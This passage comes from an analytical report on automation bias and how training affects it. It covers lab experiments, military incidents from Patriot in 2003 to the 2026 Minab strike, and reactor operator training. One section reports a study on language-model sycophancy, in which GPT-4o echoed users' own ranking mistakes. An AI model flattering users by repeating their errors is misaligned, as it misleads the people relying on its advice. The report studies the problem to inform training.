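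The last row shows that the training had a narrow effect. Practice with missed faults made students look at the readings more often when no alarm was on, about 19 times a minute compared with 14, but did not make them more likely to question a diagnosis. In the 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, by contrast, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the tool performs. For a track-sorting tool, that would mean including at least one launch it fails to flag and one satellite or piece of debris it labels as a missile.

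These groups were small, and Bahner and colleagues do not say whether they assigned students to them at random. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) randomly assigned 88 engineering students to groups. All had learned to diagnose faults by hand and had passed a test. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then worked correctly for either half an hour or two hours before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis.

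| Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis | Earlier failure | No earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| After half an hour | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| After two hours | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Total | 2 of 44 (4.5%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |

The totals are good evidence that experiencing one failure reduces errors of commission. But nearly all of the difference comes from the students who worked for half an hour. After two hours, the two groups were almost the same. With so few errors, this could be chance, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of how long the system had worked correctly. The table therefore doesn't prove that the protection fades, but the researchers showed a reduction in errors only over the shorter period.

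The change in checking lasted longer. Throughout the two hours, students who had experienced an early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take significantly longer, which suggests that more thorough checking need not take much extra time. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and recovered slowly, without reaching the other group's level.

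Even thorough checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five seem to have taken in little or nothing from those readings. An instructor could catch this by asking a crew what the screens showed, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, but not by recording only whether the crew opened the right ones.

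Exposure to failures may not be enough if people don't recognise them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians incorrect AI classifications and evidence about how well a treatment worked. The physicians trusted the classifications and did not use the evidence to override them. In one of the two experiments the treatment had no effect, and the physicians did not notice. Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study did not get better at judging the AI over 15 cases, but apparently nobody told them the correct diagnoses. In the Berlin experiment with missed faults, the experimenter's feedback ensured that students knew the aid had failed. An exercise for a warning crew would need the same kind of debriefing.

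### Drilling independent checks

The experiments have not isolated the effect of practice at checking a tool's answer against other evidence, though it sounds like the most direct remedy. The Berlin researchers taught all their participants to diagnose faults without the aid and told them all to cross-check it, so they had no comparison group without this training. Their results do show that people often don't check the aid even when they are able to. In the experiment with missed faults, 74% of the students accepted a wrong diagnosis after four hours of practice at finding faults themselves. The figure was much lower among Reichenbach and colleagues' students, who had to pass a test first, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

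Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people to check a language model for sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sixty people with little experience of chatbots ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving an emergency, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant one of two further videos. One gave general tips on writing prompts, and the other taught participants to leave out their own assumptions and ask for criticism and evidence.

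The sycophancy lesson made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistakes at the same place in the ranking. It did not reduce the share of users' mistakes that appeared in the model's advice or make the final rankings more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough to make a model's support independent of what its user already thinks. For an intelligence analyst, this means asking a model to criticise an assessment is a poor substitute for a source that has never seen the assessment. The lesson was only a short video, and longer practice might work better.

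Some researchers have built the check into the display instead. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the trial with 44 doctors, tested this with 72 doctors who had AI training. They received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were wrong. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on accuracy ratings by three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without. Because all the doctors had AI training, the trial tested the cues, not the training, but the result suggests that trained people still benefit from a prompt when they make a decision. The ratings would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake.

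Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians defer more to an AI whose answer comes first, so crews could also practise judging a track before they see the software's label. Drills might also make crews more likely to check the software by making checking quicker, but that has yet to be shown.

### Cadets and civilians compared

The study whose participants are closest to nuclear staff is by Kahn and colleagues, who compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of extra credit. They were compared with 702 people from Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey of 2022 who were 25 or under and had some university education. Both groups did the aircraft task from that survey, with advice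 from an AI or a human analyst.

The main results cover only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where people could check it against a guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The denominators of these percentages appear to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. About half of the advice was wrong, so cadets followed wrong advice in roughly 8% of the rounds where they received it, and the public did so in roughly 18%. A separate analysis of 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the participants, gives 8.3% and 18.2%. By either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

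Kahn and colleagues label the last row "algorithm aversion" and report no significant difference between the two groups. Doubling these figures in the same way would mean that both groups rejected about nine-tenths of the AI's correct advice, which is hard to believe. The count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The row is therefore weak evidence of whether cadets reject good advice too often.

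The cadets also responded more sensibly than the public to information about testing. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the source was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Elsewhere the paper gives overall rates about twice as high without explaining why, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures. The researchers randomised the correctness of the advice separately, so a well-tested source was no more likely to be right in this experiment, but with a real tool, giving more weight to well-tested sources would usually help.

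Kahn and colleagues interpret the difference as initial evidence that training helps. West Point teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and its responsible use, and the cadets scored higher than the public on AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. They were also more enthusiastic about AI's benefits, more worried about its dangers, and less likely to think it more accurate than people. These results are consistent with the idea that education produces calibrated reliance, but they could have other explanations.

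The researchers did not assign the cadets to training. West Point selects its students, fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been careful decision-makers before they arrived. They were also all American, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues concede they cannot prove that training caused the difference, and they leave the mechanism to future research. Their closing claim that the results suggest training can reduce such biases is harder to justify.

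Another problem is that chatbots became common in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is fair. But they also write that greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher AI scores, so they can't credit West Point with the whole lead.

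The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. Some of the public may also not have tried very hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* suggests that weak incentives explain much of the automation bias in online samples. Skill at the task may protect people even without any lesson about AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 residents, those with more radiology training showed far less automation bias, though the sample was too small for a precise estimate. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between cadets and public remained. But five practice rounds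 are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

Once the same analysis controlled for group, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. This result fits the training explanation least well, because if learning about AI had protected the cadets, the better informed should have made fewer errors. The index of AI background may mostly reflect everyday exposure to AI, which is not what West Point teaches, but in that case the study doesn't measure the training.

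Finally, the experiment could not detect errors of omission. Participants either received advice or finished the round without a chance to revise their answer, so nobody had to notice something a tool had failed to report. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend studying omission errors, mid-career officers and other services.

The study is good evidence that these future officers follow wrong advice less often than other young people do, but weak evidence about why. West Point could test the reason fairly easily. Because the course is compulsory, West Point could randomly choose half of the classes to receive a lesson on automation bias, give every class the aircraft task a month later, and then teach the lesson to the rest.

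### The training with the best support

| Kind of training | Errors of commission | Errors of omission |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people about automation bias | Fewer in the aviation study | No reduction in the aviation study |
| Teaching how the tool works | No clear reduction | Not tested |
| Seeing the tool fail | Fewer after a wrong diagnosis | Far fewer at the first miss, after practice with misses |
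| Drilling independent checks | Effect not isolated | Effect not isolated |

Letting trainees see the tool fail is the best-supported kind of training here, and the only one that reduced both errors. The evidence is stronger for errors of commission, where Reichenbach and colleagues randomly assigned 88 people. The effect on errors of omission was larger but was measured in only 23 students. Seeing one kind of failure in training protected people mainly against that same kind later, so a course that shows crews only false tracks would leave them unprepared for a missed launch.

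Teaching how a tool works may still be necessary, since instructors can't stage every failure and crews need some basis for recognising new ones. The experiments only show that it is unwise to rely on such teaching alone. They also provide little evidence about the opposite risk, that a crew that has repeatedly watched its software fail will stop believing correct alerts. To measure that risk too, instructors would have to count how often crews reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

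The largest gap in the evidence is about how long the benefit lasts. In the Berlin experiments, participants clearly made fewer errors of commission after half an hour, made fewer errors of omission within a 100-minute session, and checked more thoroughly over two hours. All the tests took place on the same day as the failures. A warning officer may go months or years between an exercise and a serious fault, and these experiments don't show how often the exercise would need repeating.

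## What happened when trained military users relied on automated systems?

Soldiers and sailors use automated systems for years after their training, and some of their errors have led to detailed investigations. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that the effect of automation in nuclear operations could depend on its design, interfaces, training and operator culture. Air-defence crews are a useful comparison because, like missile-warning crews, they have minutes at most to decide whether a track on a screen is an attack.

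### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its computer classifies each track by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew sits in a trailer and sees each track as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must give the command to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at tracks it classifies as threats unless someone stops it.

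Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this label were broad because they had to cover many types of missile. On the screen, the aircraft's symbol was coming straight at the battery.

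The crew had one quick check, an electronic system called IFF (identification friend or foe), which sends a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The crew got no answer. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the query modes. The crew could not easily ask anyone else, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and it had to reach its headquarters through another battery's radio. It had about a minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. It fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The investigators thought if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

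The ministry said the crew was fully trained, but the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on those Iraq posed or on recognising false alarms. Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so an anti-radiation missile was very unlikely, but the crew's training had given them little reason to consider that.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the second shootdown, on 2 April, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. A Patriot battery's screen showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because several Patriot radars close together were interfering with one another. The launchers were on standby and could not fire. A headquarters ordered the battery to bring them to ready, apparently as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon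 as they were ready. The missiles hit the Hornet. People had chosen to put the system in automatic mode and to ready the launchers, but nobody had deliberately decided to fire.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the identification system had performed poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suits a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles.

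This is the base-rate problem again. Suppose, for illustration, that the computer misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile labels would be on friendly aircraft, even though it classified 99.99% of sorties correctly. A crew that had learned to trust the label would not know that it was wrong so often.

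### What Hawley found about training

After the war, the commander of the Army's air-defence school asked the Army Research Laboratory for help because he was worried about crews' lack of vigilance and their uncritical trust in automation. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, led the study. He traced the problem to two decisions the Army had made long before 2003. Its developers had automated one function after another without working out what job that left for the operators. The Army had then trained those operators mainly in routine drills, which prepared them to carry out a procedure but not to notice when it did not fit the situation.

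Hawley concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. A person with the authority to stop the system has no basis for doing so without knowing when it is likely to be wrong. The same applies to the promise of keeping a human in the loop in NC3. Hawley wanted crews to spend much more time on realistic problems, including tracks that the computer had misclassified. He also thought that supervising automation takes more expertise than operating a manual system, because the supervisor has to understand both the air battle and the software. The Army tended to assume the opposite and gave the job to junior people who soon moved on.

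The Army changed Patriot's software and procedures and introduced advanced courses for some crew members. But in 2017 Hawley was still arguing that the Army had not dealt with the underlying problems of training and experience. Changing software is easier than changing how soldiers' careers are organized. Keeping a crew together for years leaves the Army less flexibility in filling every other post, and the benefit is hard to see because it consists of accidents avoided.

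His findings about how the training worked are strong, because he knew the system and its crews for decades. But he did not measure the training's effect, since he never compared how many friendly aircraft would have been shot down by crews trained his way and by crews trained the old way.

### The Navy's Aegis culture

Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, is at least as automated as Patriot, but its crews appear to think about the automation differently. Before an operation, the ship's officers choose and test rules, called doctrine, that specify which tracked objects the system may engage and how much human approval each engagement needs. The settings range from manual control to a mode in which Aegis fires without further approval at anything that meets the conditions. Crews can block firing with a switch, and they reserve the most automatic mode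 for attacks too fast for people to handle.

In *Army of None*, Scharre contrasts Aegis with Patriot in 2003. The Aegis officers he met saw the automation as a way to carry out their own plan, so they had to know exactly what they had told it to do. Patriot crews had trusted the computer's judgement over their own. An officer who has helped set a system's rules knows which tracks those rules will catch by mistake, and that kind of knowledge would also help a missile-warning crew.

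Scharre based his comparison largely on interviews and a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre, and people who run a training centre are likely to describe their culture at its best. Two Aegis cruisers have also made serious errors, one before the period he describes and one after his book appeared.

#### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the recorded Aegis data with what the crew said and did.

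The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The military code may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the runway while the airliner flew on. Nothing similar explains the reports of a descent. Fogarty concluded that, once the crew had the idea that the aircraft was an F-14, stress and expectation led some of them to unconsciously distort the data to fit it. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

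The crew would have done better to trust the computer's data, so this error was not automation bias. But the data were hard to read. The large displays did not show the aircraft's altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small screen and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, which was also tracking the airliner, judged that it was not a threat. That suggests the data were good enough to reach the right answer, although the *Sides* was not in the same gun battle.

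Fogarty recommended better displays and more attention to how people perform under stress. The Navy then started a research programme on decision-making under stress, which worked on both displays and team training. It is not known how many lives either remedy alone would have saved.

#### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

On the night of 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, fired at two American Super Hornets returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected and survived. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, and that the ship also treated a third jet as a possible threat. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking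 the carrier group that night, and that the cruiser had mistaken the first jet for one of their anti-ship missiles.

Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share tracks, had failed for about three hours that evening. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigators found an "expectation and false belief" among the crew that the link and the IFF (identification friend or foe) system were working properly. Observers aboard also thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The absence of a friendly signal is little evidence of an enemy unless the identification equipment is working.

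The carrier group's legal officer, who was not aboard the cruiser *Gettysburg*, was the first to notice the mistake. The officer saw friendly markings on a track that others had taken for a missile, and then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain still gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The investigators wrote that the *Gettysburg*'s captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

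Scharre's account of Aegis could still be right, because one ship may fall short of its community's standards. But the *Gettysburg* case shows that a culture of knowing the system's settings has to include knowing which parts of the system are working at that moment. A course on shore can teach crews to keep asking for that information but can't supply it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

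The American military's recent troubles with AI began with the information that commanders receive, before any decision to fire. In September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence, which an analyst had prepared with an AI chatbot, had almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report had circulated that spring, during the war with Iran.

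*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an incident known almost entirely from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. In their account, an analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report. As the report spread, armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft took off. The operation stopped when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

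The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter relies on the press report and refers to a "potential" AI hallucination. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure. The public therefore has good reason to think something like this happened, but no official confirmation.

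AI's exact role is also uncertain. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also notes, so an outsider can't tell whether the chatbot invented a fact, misread the manifest or repeated an error from one of its sources. Accounts also differ on who discovered the problem. Schuler credits officials who reviewed the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst who found that AI had generated the report. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is the source's judgement of how China would have responded to a boarding that didn't happen.

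*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be right about the analyst, but there is no public record of what the analyst checked, how much time they had, or what training they had received. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, gave Keating a more cautious explanation. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources.

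On Schneider's account, what was missing was the old habit of tracing a claim about cargo back to the document that listed it. An analyst who always did this would probably have caught the error without ever having heard of neural networks. The readers apparently saw an ordinary intelligence report in the usual format, so a lesson on chatbot errors would have helped them only if the report had carried the kind of disclosure that Shanahan recommends. According to Schuler, CNN also found that US military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

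### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

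The school stood beside or inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but it had been visibly separate for a decade. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated data* (The Times of Israel, 2026, carrying Reuters) reports that the military's own investigation had found US forces likely responsible. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published that investigation.

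#### How the error got through

The rest of the account comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Just Security summarises reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the military site, and that officers at US Central Command used those data to create target coordinates without checking them against current images. According to *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, a US analyst had noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

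The targeting staff were also using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of Project Maven. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes it as combining radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications in one picture of the battlefield. The system also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests how. CCTV reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

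If those anonymous accounts are accurate, this was an error of omission. Staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the data were current, but the software may never have been checking. This differs from trusting a tool too much at a job it does, because experience of Maven's accuracy would not have corrected the mistake. A single sentence in a course, such as "Maven does not check the age of its data," might have corrected it. This may be the clearest case for teaching users a tool's limits, if the accounts are true and somebody at Central Command knew this limit well enough to teach it.

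#### The dispute over AI's part

In March 2026 officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and blamed ordinary human failure. The sources for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) agreed. They said that the compound was probably on a target list the US military built up over decades, and that human analysts had missed the changes in the images and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made that error.

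By September, the reported findings had changed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the internal review, who listed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and an over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline goes further than the text by naming only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it does not show how carefully that person checked the target.

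The two sets of reports can both be right. People put a wrong label in a database years before the war, and other people then relied on software to catch it. It is still disputed whether they would have looked harder without Maven. The legal and military review that Albergotti describes existed before AI, and Reuters found the school just by looking at Iranian business listings.

Speed is another possible cause. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. But the compound was a fixed target, and according to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers normally look at such targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new images. It is unknown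 whether anyone asked for this at Minab. If each check took ten minutes, an invented figure, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The number of qualified staff would then have been a bigger obstacle than the deadline.

Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, told the Los Angeles Times something similar. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports his view that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career over two decades. By 2017 he could barely find people to do the work, and a short course on AI would not make up for their absence.

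The known remedies again rely partly on software. Palantir has upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before it makes a recommendation, according to Keating. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes may well catch the next outdated label. They also give staff more reason to expect Maven to flag old data, so staff will now need to know which kinds it still misses.

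Agahi uses Minab to warn against relying on AI in nuclear early warning without verifying the intelligence it uses. The case most closely resembles the work of people who maintain nuclear target lists or write intelligence assessments, who usually have days to check the intelligence. A warning crew has minutes and mostly fresh data, so its problems are more like those of the Patriot crews.

### How much depended on training

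One way to separate training from the other causes is to ask whether a better-trained person in the same position, with the same equipment, rules and time, would have acted differently. The answers below are judgements, and those for 2026 assume that the anonymous accounts are accurate.

| Case | What better training might have changed | What it could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew might have doubted that Iraq had fired an anti-radiation missile. | The wrong label, the silent transponder and the missing communications equipment |
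| Hornet, 2003 | Someone might have realised that "ready" in automatic mode meant "fire". | The false missile track |
| Airliner, 1988 | Operators might have read the height again before reporting a descent. | A display that did not show the trend, and the gun battle |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | The crew might have tested whether the link and the IFF system were working. | The equipment failures themselves |
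| Chinese ship, 2026 | The analyst might have checked the chatbot's claim against the manifest. | A report format that hid the use of AI from its readers |
| Minab, 2026 | Staff might have looked at a current image. | The 2019 note in an unconnected system, and the shortage of staff |

In every case, a better-trained person could have done something useful, and a change to equipment or procedure would also have made the error less likely. A display could show whether an aircraft is climbing, a launcher could require confirmation before it leaves standby in automatic mode, and a database could block a target whose latest image is ten years old. Such changes work even when the crew is tired or new. However, each one addresses only the failure its designers had in mind, and training is meant to help with the others.

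Rules of engagement affect how much training can achieve. The crew that shot down the Tornado had permission to fire in self-defence on the evidence they had, so an officer with doubts would have had to risk the crew's lives by holding fire on a suspicion. If the rules had required a second source before firing at that kind of track, even a crew that trusted the system might have waited. Training also achieves less when there is little time to apply it. The crew had one minute, so knowledge that took three minutes to apply would have been no use to them, but the targeting staff in the Minab case could have used it.

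The cases also show that more training is not always better. Patriot crews had learned in training to trust their system, and more hours of similar training would presumably have strengthened that trust.

### Why comparing cases cannot isolate the effect of training

The cultures of Patriot and Aegis may not fully explain their different results, because almost everything else about them differs too. A ship's captain has many years of experience, while a Patriot battery's fire-control officer may be a new lieutenant. The displays, threats, rules and amount of friendly air traffic also differ, and any of these could account for part of the difference in results.

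The cases also include only failures. Crews that doubted a wrong label and held their fire seldom appear in investigations, so the cases can't show how often training succeeded. Suppose that 90% of crews have taken a course that halves their rate of serious error. Out of every 100 crews, the 90 trained ones would cause as many errors as 45 untrained ones. Since the other 10 crews are untrained, trained crews would account for 45 out of every 55 errors, or 82%. A reader who saw only the accident reports would notice that most of the crews had taken the course, and might conclude that it was useless.

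Knowing the outcome also biases investigators. After a shootdown, they can easily identify training that the crew should have had and didn't. If an F-14 had attacked the *Vincennes*, an inquiry might have praised the same crew for its quick reactions. Official inquiries also choose which causes to emphasise, and a finding of poor training may suit a manufacturer, while a finding of poor software may suit a commander.

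Another problem is that the public knows only about the recent cases that leaked. The three senators asked the inspectors general whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed. Without a count of any such failures and of the errors that users caught in time, nobody outside the military can calculate an error rate for trained users or anyone else.

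## What does reactor operator training show?

Reactor crews, like missile-warning crews, supervise automated systems that are nearly always right but whose rare mistakes can be disastrous. Unlike the armed forces, the civil nuclear industry publishes many of its training rules and its accident history.

### What the crew at Three Mile Island misunderstood

On 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only whether the control system was signalling the valve to open. When the light went out, the crew concluded that the valve was shut.

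The crew also misjudged how much water was in the reactor. No instrument measured this directly, so operators inferred it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling loop. Because the open valve was at the top of that tank, the level there rose while the reactor was losing water. Instructors had taught operators never to let the pressuriser fill up, because they would then lose control of the pressure. So when emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost water, the crew turned them down, and about half of the core melted.

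The crew had trusted one signal too much and overridden automation that was responding correctly. Training in general scepticism might have corrected the first error, but it could have made the second more likely. The operators instead needed to know what the light measured and that the pressuriser can fill while the reactor empties.

John Kemeny's presidential commission found that training had not prepared the crew at Three Mile Island for the accident. The manufacturer's simulator, on which they had practised, was not programmed to reproduce such an accident. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water before they found the fault. The warning from that incident never reached the Three Mile Island crew.

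### Simulators, licences and repeated examinations

After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civil regulator, tightened its requirements for training and examinations, and in 1987 it made simulators part of the licensing rules. Most plants now have a replica of their own control room, where a computer model of the reactor drives the instruments. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to the reactor's pressure, temperature and water level without first working out what had gone wrong. Similar procedures would have helped the NORAD crews of June 1980, because their checklists apparently had no step for handling a display that nobody trusted.

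The NRC licenses each reactor operator for a particular plant. Candidates usually train for more than a year before taking a written examination and an operating test, which includes simulator scenarios with failed instruments and equipment. A licence lasts six years, but its holder must pass an operating test every year and a written examination every two years. Crews typically spend about one week in five or six in training.

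PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* describes a draft guide, open for comment until May 2026, under which a simulator's scope and fidelity should suit operating tests, refresher training and the practice that candidates need to qualify. NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that examiners now grade errors in the operating test more closely according to their importance for safety. An examiner of warning crews could similarly deduct more for a missed launch than for time wasted on a false track.

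This system shows that an industry can keep a whole workforce practising for accidents that most operators will never see, but not how many errors the practice prevents. Plants also changed their instruments, procedures and equipment in the same years, for example by adding a direct indicator of the relief valve's position, and no plant runs with untrained crews for comparison.

### Experiments in simulated control rooms

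Much of the research on automation in control rooms comes from Halden, Norway, where licensed crews have taken part in experiments on full-scale simulators since the 1980s. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* lists collaboration between people and automation among the international programme's research areas for 2024–2026.

One Halden experiment tested the common prediction that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Critics replied that the kind of automation was a poor choice for the test, that the operators' own ratings supported the effect, and that the experiment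 may have been too small to detect it. Jamieson and Skraaning had written in an earlier exchange with Kaber that, over twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance.

The dispute is a reason to be cautious about the laboratory results on training. Students who learned to check a simulated life-support system may not behave like crews who have worked together for years on equipment they know well. The NRC has had the same concern about its own research. After three baseline experiments, it recruited formerly licensed operators for a fourth to see whether the findings held for them.

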